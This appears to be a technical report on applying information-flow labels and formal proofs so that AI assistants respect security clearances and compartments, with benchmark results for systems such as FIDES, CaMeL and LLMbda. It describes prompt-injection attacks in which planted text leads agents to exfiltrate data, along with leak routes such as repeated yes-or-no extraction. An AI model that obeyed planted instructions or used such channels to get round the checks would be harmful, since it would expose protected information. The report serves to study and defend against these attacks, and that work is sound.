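Suppose an Asia analyst with a TOP SECRET clearance and admission to the CHINA compartment has two reports about the same ship. Both are SECRET, but one has no compartment and the other is in the CHINA compartment. The analyst asks the assistant to summarize both and email the summary to the Iraq analyst, who is admitted only to the IRAQ compartment. In the table, ∅ means no compartments.

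| Event | Label of the context |
|---|---|
| The request arrives | (UNCLASSIFIED, ∅) |
| The assistant reads the shipping report | (SECRET, ∅) |
| It reads the CHINA report | (SECRET, {CHINA}) |
| The model writes a summary and requests the email tool | (SECRET, {CHINA}) |
| The software compares this with the Iraq analyst's label, (TOP SECRET, {IRAQ}), and refuses | (SECRET, {CHINA}) |

The Iraq analyst's clearance is higher than necessary, but it doesn't make up for the missing compartment. The software would refuse to send the summary even if it contained only an arrival date from the shipping report, because nobody can show that the CHINA report had no effect on the summary. If the assistant had emailed a summary of the shipping report before opening the CHINA report, the email would have gone through.

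The first row follows FIDES's default, which treats the user's messages as public and trusted. The public label would be wrong if the request named a source. FIDES allows other starting labels, and on a classified network the software should probably start from the label the user is working at.

### How fast labels creep

Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and each document is open to 80% of them, with the readers of each document chosen independently. A summary of n documents is then open to 0.8ⁿ of the staff.

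| Documents summarized | Share of staff who may read the summary | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 800 |
| 3 | 51% | 512 |
| 5 | 33% | 328 |
| 10 | 11% | 107 |
| 20 | 1% | 12 |

Real access lists aren't independent. If the same 800 people can read all ten documents, they can all read the summary. But a summary of two restricted documents, one from each of two desks with no members in common, has no permitted readers.

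Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far better design can reduce label creep. The size of a system and the way its tools are divided among its parts had a large effect. Some features of a system's structure had rank correlations as high as 0.96 with the loss of usefulness (1 is a perfect correlation). But no design prevented the loss entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to downgrade labels.

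Costa and colleagues mention another remedy, from earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues. Software looks for the few messages that seem to have shaped the model's response, then generates a new response from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. FIDES could use this method, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

### Variables the planner does not read

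FIDES slows label creep by keeping some results out of the context. If a result would raise the context's label, the software stores it in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. When the tool runs, the software fills in the contents and checks their label.

In the ship example, the planner might see only the names "report_1" and "report_2". It could call the email tool to send report_1, the shipping report, to the Iraq analyst, and the software would allow this because that report has no compartment. A request to send report_2, the CHINA report, would fail. The software would allow the first email even if the assistant had already fetched both reports, because the CHINA report would no longer affect the label of everything else.

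A planner that can't read a report also can't summarize it, so FIDES adds a second, isolated model with no tools. The planner sends it a question and the name of a variable. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, labeled with the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the isolated model read. A summary of report_1 alone could therefore go to the Iraq analyst. Planted instructions in a report might distort the summary, but they couldn't make the isolated model send anything.

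Some tasks depend on information in the hidden text. One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. To check whether one does, the planner can query the isolated model for an answer in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no", and receive only that answer instead of the emails. The software enforces the format by letting the model generate only tokens that fit it. The answer's label also records the format, so a rule can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text.

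This exception works better for trust than for secrecy. An attacker can hardly fit instructions into the word "yes", but that word may reveal the secret if the question was whether a report names a source aboard the ship. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among about a million possibilities. An agency should therefore keep the report's full confidentiality label on a short answer unless someone authorizes a lower one, and limit how many such answers the planner may read.

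The planner can also open a variable and read the whole text. The context then takes on the text's label, just as it would have if the text had never been stored in a variable.

### Checking the reply

By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not replies to the user, which it treats as inconsequential. This is reasonable if the user may read everything the tools return, but unsafe if a tool has wider access than the user, if colleagues share a memory, or if several people read the same conversation. If the Iraq analyst asked for the CHINA report and the search tool returned it, the assistant could display it unchecked, because replying requires no further tool call.

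To enforce clearances, an agency must add a check that the user's label dominates the reply's label and that everyone who will see the reply is in its reader set. The change to FIDES would be small because, as Costa and colleagues point out, the software can check every action the planner chooses, including the final reply.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system in which the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, already includes this check. It applies a separate rule to what appears on the user's screen, replacing forbidden items with a redaction marker and showing the rest of the reply. The marker reveals that something is missing, which may itself be sensitive.

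Filtering documents by the user's permissions is still the better first step. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding labels to least-privilege access control, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Labels cover what happens to data after access is granted, such as when an Asia analyst's assistant emails a CHINA report to the wrong colleague.

### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

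Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each task has a harmless version and versions where an attacker has planted instructions in the data that tools return. The benchmark measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's.

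Costa and colleagues used an attack in which the planted text names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call. Against a basic planner with no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES without its checks allowed 21, and a defense that removes unnecessary tools before the task begins allowed 20. With suitable policies switched on, no injections succeeded against FIDES or against the basic planner with labels, so the checks stopped the attacks. Variables helped the agent get more work done under those checks.

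AgentDojo still recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them and didn't count them as real injections. Some of the recorded successes in their tests were tool calls that the software had blocked. Others changed only the text of a reply, for example by making the agent recommend a particular hotel. FIDES isn't designed to prevent such changes, so an adversary's document could still mislead an analyst.

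The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models from 2024.

| Planner and model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Basic, with checks, o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
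| FIDES, with checks, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

When both planners followed the same policies, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. It still completed far fewer than the unprotected planner, which averaged 84%. In the travel setting, FIDES did worse than the basic planner because GPT-4o often misused variables and because the policies allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so the basic planner lost little performance.

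More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks required the planner to choose its actions based on what it read. In many banking tasks, for instance, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids.

These figures are weak evidence about need-to-know enforcement. The tested version created variables only for untrusted data, not for secret data, and didn't enforce fixed answer formats. It also let an email go out if the recipients were allowed to read it or if the model had requested the email in a trusted context. Under that rule, the Asia analyst could have sent the CHINA report to the Iraq analyst just by asking the assistant. Costa and colleagues defined a stricter rule that requires both conditions, but they used it for only one of 27 tools, the one that adds people to calendar events. An agency would need something like the stricter rule for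 every tool that shares data, and it would probably see more refusals than the table shows.

### Planning with the rules in view

The FIDES planner isn't given the policies, so it often discovers a rule only by breaking it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES that receives the labels and each tool's rule. Before opening a variable, Prudentia must explain why it needs the contents and what it will do next.

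Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten tasks, an ordinary system that reads it may need the user to approve each one. With Prudentia, the user can declare the email trustworthy once, and the agent then carries out all ten.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests compared protected and unprotected agents under different conditions. Real agents usually ask a person to approve consequential actions, but the tests allowed unlimited approvals for unprotected agents and none for protected agents. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The last column gives the average number of approvals across all tasks an agent completed in one run of the benchmark.

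| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic label tracking | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

People may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, since those who see constant requests tend to approve them without reading. The counts assume that a person would approve every blocked action in a task that the agent went on to complete.

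Prudentia costs more to run. With GPT-4o, a workspace task cost an estimated 1.0 cent or so with basic label tracking, 1.7 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. On banking tasks, Prudentia cost about ten times as much as basic tracking. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

Prudentia's designers deliberately gave users no way to lower a document's confidentiality label. They argue that whether someone may share private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each transfer separately. This fits need-to-know, which also depends on the recipient and the task. But approval, like the consent that Bhatt and colleagues allow, can't replace a missing clearance or compartment. Prudentia was tested with the same permissive rule for sending data as FIDES, so its low number of approvals may not carry over to agencies.

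### Labels that last between requests

An agent that saves a result needs to save its label too. If the assistant stores a summary of the CHINA report on Monday without its label, it could email the summary to the Iraq analyst on Tuesday. SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later plan retrieves the result. The planner sees only a description of what is in storage. A new request inherits the labels of earlier requests only if its plan retrieves their results, which limits label creep.

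If a plan breaks a rule, SPA ends the request before any tool runs and doesn't let the model revise the plan. Girrens and Wang chose this so that the model couldn't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. This is the opposite of Prudentia's approach and is less forgiving of honest mistakes.

SPA was tested with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on the AgentDojo benchmark and on a version of that benchmark that splits each task into a conversation of two to five requests.

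| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks | Attacks that succeeded without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Writing the plan first had already stopped nearly all of these attacks. The label checks prevented very few more and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. About 53% of runs on single requests ended because the plan failed a check, usually for passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks were a weak test of delayed injection. SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs counted as successes in the last column.

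SPA would need changes to handle a library of documents with different labels. Each tool has one fixed output label because SPA checks the plan before it knows which documents a search will return. A single search tool for the whole library would have to label every result with the join of all the labels in the library. An agency could avoid this by providing a separate search tool for each compartment.

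### Rules written into the programming language

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what effects it may have. If a developer asks for a program that only returns a whole number, a type checker rejects any program that also tries to delete a file, before any of it runs. Developers can also express an agency's rules as types, and those rules apply to both the agent's code and the surrounding software.

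Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, controls information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library whose design other researchers had already proved sound. LIO keeps a current label that changes as a program reads data, and it stops the program if the program tries to write somewhere the label doesn't allow. The agent can give a task to a sub-agent that has its own current label and receive the result as a sealed, labeled value. Unlike the isolated model in FIDES, the sub-agent may use tools, as long as its label permits each action.

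ELBA's results show that the standard AgentDojo attacks have become too easy a test. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 each resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack setting, even with no policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with any planted text it read, so that it carried out the attacker's request.

Each model received 735 of these forced injections. Between 114 and 310 succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is better evidence than a low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark, because it shows what the software does once the model has failed.

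The policies also blocked legitimate work. Under the simulated attack, the models completed 40% to 48% of the users' tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without them. Without an attack, ELBA with policies completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL, a 2025 system whose planner writes a whole program before seeing any data, completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL, mostly because it calls the model again as data arrives.

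### Handing work to another agent

Agents increasingly delegate parts of a task to other agents, and a label can be lost when they do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL-protected agents. One searched a database, one sent messages and the third coordinated them. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

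The first two agents to handle the text treated it as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its message to the messaging agent. That agent treats anything from the coordinator as an instruction from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by separating the message into trusted instructions and variables that keep their labels. The receiving planner reads only the instructions, and software keeps anything derived from a tool's result out of them. Across five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL. This fell to 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and to zero when the labels also crossed between agents.

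Most of the loss in usefulness came from CaMeL itself. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and carrying the labels across lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

These tests had no rules about who may receive data, but a confidentiality label could be lost in the same way. If the Asia analyst's agent sent another agent a summary of the CHINA report, and the second agent gave that message FIDES's default label for user messages, the second agent would treat the summary as public and could send it to anyone.

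## What the security proofs cover and leave out

Unlike a benchmark, a proof can cover every possible input, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the agent and to the property its designers chose. Researchers have proved several properties for agents, and some would be much more useful than others for separating an agency's compartments.

### Explicit secrecy

The guarantee for FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking planner, is explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues model an agent's tools as reading and writing a single store of data, in which each item is either secret or public. Two versions of the store, d₁ and d₂, match if their public items are identical. Suppose the agent runs on d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the store. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every matching d₂,

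g(d₁) matches g(d₂)

If someone changed the secrets and repeated exactly the same tool calls, the public items would stay the same. Noninterference is stricter because the public items must stay the same even when the agent chooses its calls again after the secrets change.

Explicit secrecy permits the "Meeting at ten" email, because repeating the call sends the same text whatever the China report contains.

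On a literal reading, the definition also misses a cruder leak. Once a tool result enters the conversation, the formal model of the agent treats it as part of the program rather than as data. If the language model then writes a source's name into a tool call, the name becomes a fixed part of g, and changing the secrets in the store does not change it. FIDES can still block that call because it labels everything the language model writes, so the software is stricter than the definition.

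Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they considered noninterference, the stronger guarantee, too restrictive. Noninterference would essentially forbid an agent to use any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that may read a secret. An assistant that had opened the CHINA report could not then order a taxi. Designers of web browsers and phone software have made the same compromise. The argument against noninterference is weaker on a classified network, where the ban on writing to lower classification levels already imposes much the same restriction.

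The definition also assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same text, but most assistants generate text partly at random.

### LLMbda

Software that tries to track implicit flows can miss some, as Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026). When a program written by CaMeL's planner branched on a secret, CaMeL updated labels only along the branch that ran, so a variable that the other branch would have changed could stay labeled public.

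CaMeL also tracked labels only inside the program it was running. After a failure, ordinary code outside the program restarted it without carrying the labels over. Whether a security check blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and nothing limited the total leaked over many attempts.

Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for writing the entire agent, including the loop that retries after an error. Every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A program can make a temporary copy of a conversation or clear it, so developers can isolate an untrusted document without adopting a fixed design. If the model replies with code, that code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If a program acting on a secret condition tries to add a message to a conversation with a lower label, the software stops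 the program.

Their main theorem adapts noninterference to models that answer at random and to runs that may never finish. Take two starting states that differ only in secrets the observer may not see. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome q from each. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs hang or fail a label check. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

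μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q

If every run finishes, all three sets must be identical, and the observer learns nothing. But the theorem allows one secret to lead to "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each while another leads to "yes" with probability 0.5 and otherwise hangs, because the first secret's set can serve as ω. It rules out an agent that shows "yes" 90% of the time for one secret and "no" 90% of the time for the other, because the probabilities in ω would have to add up to at least 1.8.

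The total variation distance between the two sets is at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish. If runs hang or stop early 2% of the time, the distance is at most 0.02, which is small for one request but could add up over many.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They also wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean and proved that it behaves as the theory describes, so the guarantee applies to the software that runs the agent and calls the model. The guarantee doesn't extend to outside tools, because LLMbda treats all data sources as part of the program. A real mail server could break it by behaving differently from the simulated version.

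### LLMbda on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori first tries out its plan on artificial data, so that error messages from failed attempts can't carry an attacker's text into the final version. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs (nine attacks per task, three models, three repetitions). In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan had explicitly marked the file as trusted, which LLMbda allows. The attack failed when the researchers removed that option.

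The labels account for only part of this success. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack depended on tools that the agent's plan would never call, so only the other 47 tested the labels.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori, unable to mark data as trusted | Not reported | 54.2 |
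| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5 | 37.5 |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so Randori and the unchecked version of CaMeL performed about equally well. The comparison with the checked version is less fair, because Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's policies.

A further theorem shows that marking data as trusted never weakens the protection of secrets. No such theorem covers lowering a secrecy label. The same mathematics could provide one, but its guarantee would be about trust, not secrecy. The banking tests involved outside attackers rather than two cleared colleagues with different permissions.

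### Relative security

Some assistants disclose private data by design, for example by answering any meeting request with the user's calendar. Such an assistant would violate noninterference even if it worked perfectly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the assistant with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same software checks but never obeys planted instructions. The assistant is relatively secure if any attacker who can use it to tell two possible secrets apart could also do so through the reference agent, perhaps with a different message.

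Comparing the assistant with a reference agent suits prompt injection because it separates disclosures caused by an attack from those the task already involves, and nobody has to write a disclosure policy for each task. If a planted instruction makes the calendar assistant send a password reset code, the assistant fails because no message would make the reference agent reveal it.

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents and checked the proofs with the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. One general result supports a simple defense in which the agent, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, permanently loses every tool that planted instructions could call. The agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan, provided that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that no secret affects when the model obeys. However, an agent that loses its email tool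 this way can't reply to the message it has just read.

Relative security does not guarantee that need-to-know is enforced, because the definition doesn't cover whether the recipient should have the information. If an agency designed its assistant to give CHINA reports to anyone who asked, the reference agent would do the same, and the assistant would meet the definition. Dongol also accepts a case in which a planted instruction gets the calendar sent to someone who never requested a meeting. Although this "violates task authorisation", a genuine request would have produced the same disclosure.

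Relative security also does not limit how much an attacker learns. Suppose a source is one of 1,000 officials, and the reference agent lets each user guess one name and answers "yes" or "no". A planted instruction makes the real assistant send the attacker the source's name. The assistant is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have distinguished any two names by guessing one of them to the reference agent, even though finding the source that way would normally take hundreds of sessions. The assistant fails Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, which requires the attacker's message to the reference agent to be independent of the secret.

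Dongol also proves that if the reference agent reveals nothing beyond a stated set of facts, neither does a relatively secure assistant. An agency could therefore prove that the reference agent, which ignores attackers, follows the agency's need-to-know rules, then extend the result to the real assistant. This approach applies only to agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted text, which excludes agents in which the model chooses every call.

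### A three-level theorem for personal data

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) prove a confidentiality theorem for assistants that handle one person's email and documents. Their system, FlowSeal, puts outside recipients at the lowest of three levels, the agent's working memory in the middle, and the owner's sensitive records at the top. Software checks every attempt to write or share. Under the theorem, nothing derived from a sensitive record can reach an unapproved outside recipient unless a separate language model wrongly judges the text safe.

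Without this exception, the assistant could not write to most outsiders after reading a sensitive record. The checking model sees the protected records and the proposed text but not the conversation, so a requester can't try to persuade it. But it is still a language model, and the theorem does not limit its error rate. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative defense.

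One of the attacks reveals secrets without the assistant writing anything. The attacker shares a list that mixes true and false claims about a person, asks the assistant to delete the false ones, and reads the true ones that remain. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defense and none under FlowSeal.

The theorem would need changes for classified work because, like Glukhov and colleagues' framework, it does not account for compartments. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection and side channels, and a user might get past the checking model by asking for the answer in code.

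### Release budgets

A system that makes an exception for short answers has to account for the total information they reveal. If each of k answers comes from a list of N options, they can reveal up to k log₂ N bits, or k bits if each is yes or no. A 12-letter name made of arbitrary letters contains about 56.4 bits, so the answers to 57 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to reveal it, and a rule that checks each answer separately would approve them all.

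The software therefore needs a running total. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a system for running agents developed at Amazon, propose two totals for every type of information K. One counts the bytes of K that the agent has read, and the other counts the bytes it has sent since it first read any. Then

leak(K) ≤ min(total read, total sent)

An agent that reads 64 bytes of restricted data and sends two 50-byte messages can leak at most 64 bytes, because the limit is the smaller of the total read and the total sent. Applying the limit to each message separately would give 100 bytes. If an assistant has read a whole archive, the total read is very large, so only the limit on the total sent provides real protection.

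A private agent with no network access could keep the second total small by choosing from a menu prepared by a public agent. The size of the menu would limit what each choice reveals, however much the private agent had read. Eisenach and colleagues have designed this accounting but have not yet built it into L3M.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) measures the effect of such limits in practice. A small local model works with a private document and gets help from a cloud model, which receives nothing about the document except the answer. A ledger counts each answer against a budget measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Without a budget, the system revealed a planted code in response to 46 of 48 questions designed to extract it. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, the better of two methods never revealed the code.

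Only the smaller budget gave a meaningful guarantee. The code had a million possible values, or about 13.8 nats of information, so a 16-nat budget was large enough to reveal it completely. The median answer under that method used 10 nats, so a budget that allows several ordinary answers would be too large to guarantee that a short code stays secret.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, keep a running total of estimated risk instead of counting bits. Their software adds to the total for each message according to how much it seems to help someone infer the secret, using fixed rules or a trained estimator. This could distinguish a damaging bit from a harmless one, but the estimate isn't a proven limit on leakage. Each message also carries an approved recipient, a purpose and an expiry time, which fits need-to-know better than a bit count does.

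An agency would also have to decide whose disclosures count toward a budget. If ten analysts each have a separate allowance of six bits, together they can obtain 60 bits, enough to reveal the 12-letter name. A shared budget prevents this, but one analyst could then use it up and leave colleagues without answers. And if the secret is whether the agency has a source in a particular ministry, disclosing even one bit can reveal it.

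### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees depend on the labels. FIDES assumes that data arrives with labels or that software can infer them, for example by taking an email's permitted readers from its address lines. If a label is wrong, the theorems still hold, but the system enforces the wrong restrictions on that data.

The proofs also assume that the system has correctly identified its users. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, and Dongol requires that attackers can't write to trusted sources. A trusted calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders would violate that requirement.

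The proofs also depend on developers describing their tools accurately. FIDES relies on a list of the data each tool may read and change. If a search tool saves queries in a log that everyone in the building can read, and the list omits that log, the labels won't prevent a leak through it. Dongol's assumptions fail when retrieval carries memory from one session to the next, and many assistants are designed to do this.

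Most of the proofs leave out timing. In one of Dongol's examples, a user must approve the exact text of every message before the agent can send it. An attacker plants an instruction to send private data, which succeeds only if the data happens to match the approved reply. In that case, the reply arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the messages therefore learns whether the private data matches the reply, even though the messages alone reveal nothing.

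Someone still has to write a sensible downgrading policy. *APPA* proves that a blocked call can go ahead only with a ruling that covers it, and that each ruling expires after one call. This stops an agent from reusing an old approval, but the proof can't show that the person or program giving the approval was right.

Government evaluators once examined many of these assumptions. The Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book and since replaced, graded computer products for use with classified data. Its classes B1, B2, B3 and A1, in rising order of strictness, all required security labels. Officials still had to accredit each installation separately.

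| Assumption in the agent proofs | What the Orange Book required |
|---|---|
| Labels are correct | Software that keeps labels attached to data, and an authorized user to supply the level of unlabeled imports (B1) |
| Users are who they claim to be | Individual logins, and from B2 a protected login route that other programs can't imitate |
| Tool descriptions are accurate | A complete description of the security software's interface, shown to be accurate (B2) |
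| There are no timing channels | A search for hidden storage channels (B2) and timing channels (B3), with an estimate of their capacity |
| The downgrading policy is sensible | A record of every override of the markings on printed output (B1) |

The last requirement was weaker than Bell's 1974 test for trusted programs.

Garby and colleagues went further than the Orange Book required by proving properties of LLMbda's running interpreter. Even the Orange Book's highest class, A1, required a formal specification only of the design, and developers could argue informally that the code matched it. But evaluators for the higher classes also tried to break into the whole product, including its operating system, whereas LLMbda's proofs assume that the computer beneath the interpreter works correctly.

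Eisenach and colleagues make such gaps easier to find by listing what each of their theorems depends on. For example, they prove that a file tool can't name a path outside the agent's permitted folders, but the proof covers only the text of the path. A link inside a permitted folder may point outside those folders, so the software has to check for links while it runs.

There seems to be no public case of a government relying on such proofs to accredit an agent to separate users with different clearances. The Orange Book's approach to hidden channels would also need rethinking for assistants. Its guidance accepted channels slower than one bit per second in most settings, but at that speed the 12-letter name would leak in under a minute.

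## Wrong labels and aggregation of permitted facts

Software that tracks labels can work exactly as its designers proved it would and still release a secret if a document's label is too low. Even when every label is correct, two documents may together reveal something that neither reveals alone.

### Where labels come from

In original classification, an official whose authority traces back to the president decides for the first time that information needs protection, and sets the classification level and duration. Agencies collect many of these decisions in security classification guides, which list the classified facts about a weapon or program. Anyone who later performs derivative classification takes the marking from a guide or source document.

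Only hundreds of Pentagon officials can make original classification decisions, according to an August 2026 notice that Lawrence describes. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* covered 44 components with this authority, 11 of which had no applicable classification guides. The review led the department to cut the number of guides by 15%. An outdated guide can cause errors in many documents. If it still lists a missile's range as SECRET after the government has published the figure, authors will keep marking it SECRET. If it omits a new sensor, they may leave information about the sensor unmarked.

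According to the August notice, the department's manual process led to high error rates and frequent over-classification. The notice asked companies for ideas for a replacement, so it may have emphasized the old system's faults, but older research also found labeling errors. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) describes algorithms trained on about a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The algorithms found 90% of the classified cables, with a false positive rate below 11%. Some of their apparent mistakes were actually errors by officials, who had marked some cables too high and others too low.

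Assistants make under-marking worse because they combine documents. If 2% of the reports in a library have too low a label, a summary of 20 reports has a 33% chance of drawing on at least one of them. The summary's label will still be right if another source supplies the missing level or compartment, but otherwise the summary will be under-marked too.

### Classifiers trained on declassified documents

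An agency could have a model check labels or assign them. *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2025) tested this on DISC, a collection of declassified government documents assembled at George Mason University (Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, *DISC*). The scanned text contained errors, and few of the documents were TOP SECRET. Old classification markings could also remain in the text, so a classifier might learn to rely on them instead of the content.

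The best results came from transformer models, particularly DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that sorts text into categories. Two measures describe its performance at each level. Recall is the share of documents at that level that the classifier recognizes, and precision is the share of its assignments to that level that are correct. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

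Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The macro F1 was 0.75, and recall for TOP SECRET was just over 70%.

TOP SECRET is the highest level, so every TOP SECRET document that the classifier misses gets too low a label. With 70% recall, up to 3,000 documents in an archive of 10,000 TOP SECRET documents would be mislabeled this way. A retrieval filter that correctly followed the labels would then show those documents to people without a TOP SECRET clearance.

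Gelbard and Hamilton caution that their data set was small and the human labels were uncertain. The government has also chosen to release these documents, so they may differ from those it still protects. A larger current model with access to the classification guides might do much better, and Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving models such guidance. But even at 99% recall, 100 of the 10,000 documents would carry too low a label.

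### The ACME pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force. Lawrence reports that a small-scale deployment is due within six months. In his memo, Feinberg blames existing procedures for incorrect classifications that keep data in separate systems and slow its release to the public. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which would take one person more than 2,300 working years to read at two minutes a page.

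If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. That could mean a searchable record of decisions that officials make, or software that makes the decisions itself, which would be a much larger change. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use. Federal News Network reported on November 24 that the rollout was under way (*DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling*, 2026), but there seem to be no public results yet.

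Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabeling and help information reach people who need it, including coalition partners. Wallin shared the memo's concern about over-classification. But an AI system could also misclassify information faster than people do, and people might not notice the errors before the information was shared. Allies with weaker cybersecurity would receive more information, which would give adversaries another way to get it. Wallin also questioned the pilot's seemingly short length.

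A tired officer may mark one report too low, while a model that misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake in every report the rule covers. Because the mistake is the same each time, it is easier to correct once someone finds it, but many people may have read the reports by then, so it is important to find it quickly.

### Who marks an assistant's answer

Executive Order 13526 requires each derivative classification to identify the person who made it, by name and position or by a personal identifier. An assistant can't fill that role, so the user who saves or sends its answer is presumably responsible. The March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office has no rule on who marks an AI system's output.

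Software can give every answer a provisional marking without any judgment by taking the join of the labels of everything the model read. This marking is often too high, but letting a second model read the answer and propose a lower one is risky because a classification often depends on where a fact came from. "The ship docks on Tuesday" is harmless if it comes from a published port schedule, but if only a source on board could have known it, the sentence may put that source in danger. A classifier given only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

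The order also allows only the original classifier, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority to lower a classification. Automatic marking is safer when it can only raise a label or flag one for review. If authors marked 2% of TOP SECRET reports too low and an automatic classifier caught 70% of those mistakes, 0.6% of the reports would still be marked too low. That assumes the classifier's errors are independent of the authors' errors, which is doubtful if it learned from markings by similar authors.

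Automatically raising labels in doubtful cases also has a drawback, because it reverses the rule in Order 13526 that officials with significant doubt about a level must choose the lower one. An agency could reasonably accept this for provisional markings if someone with the authority to correct them has time to do so.

### When the whole is more secret than its parts

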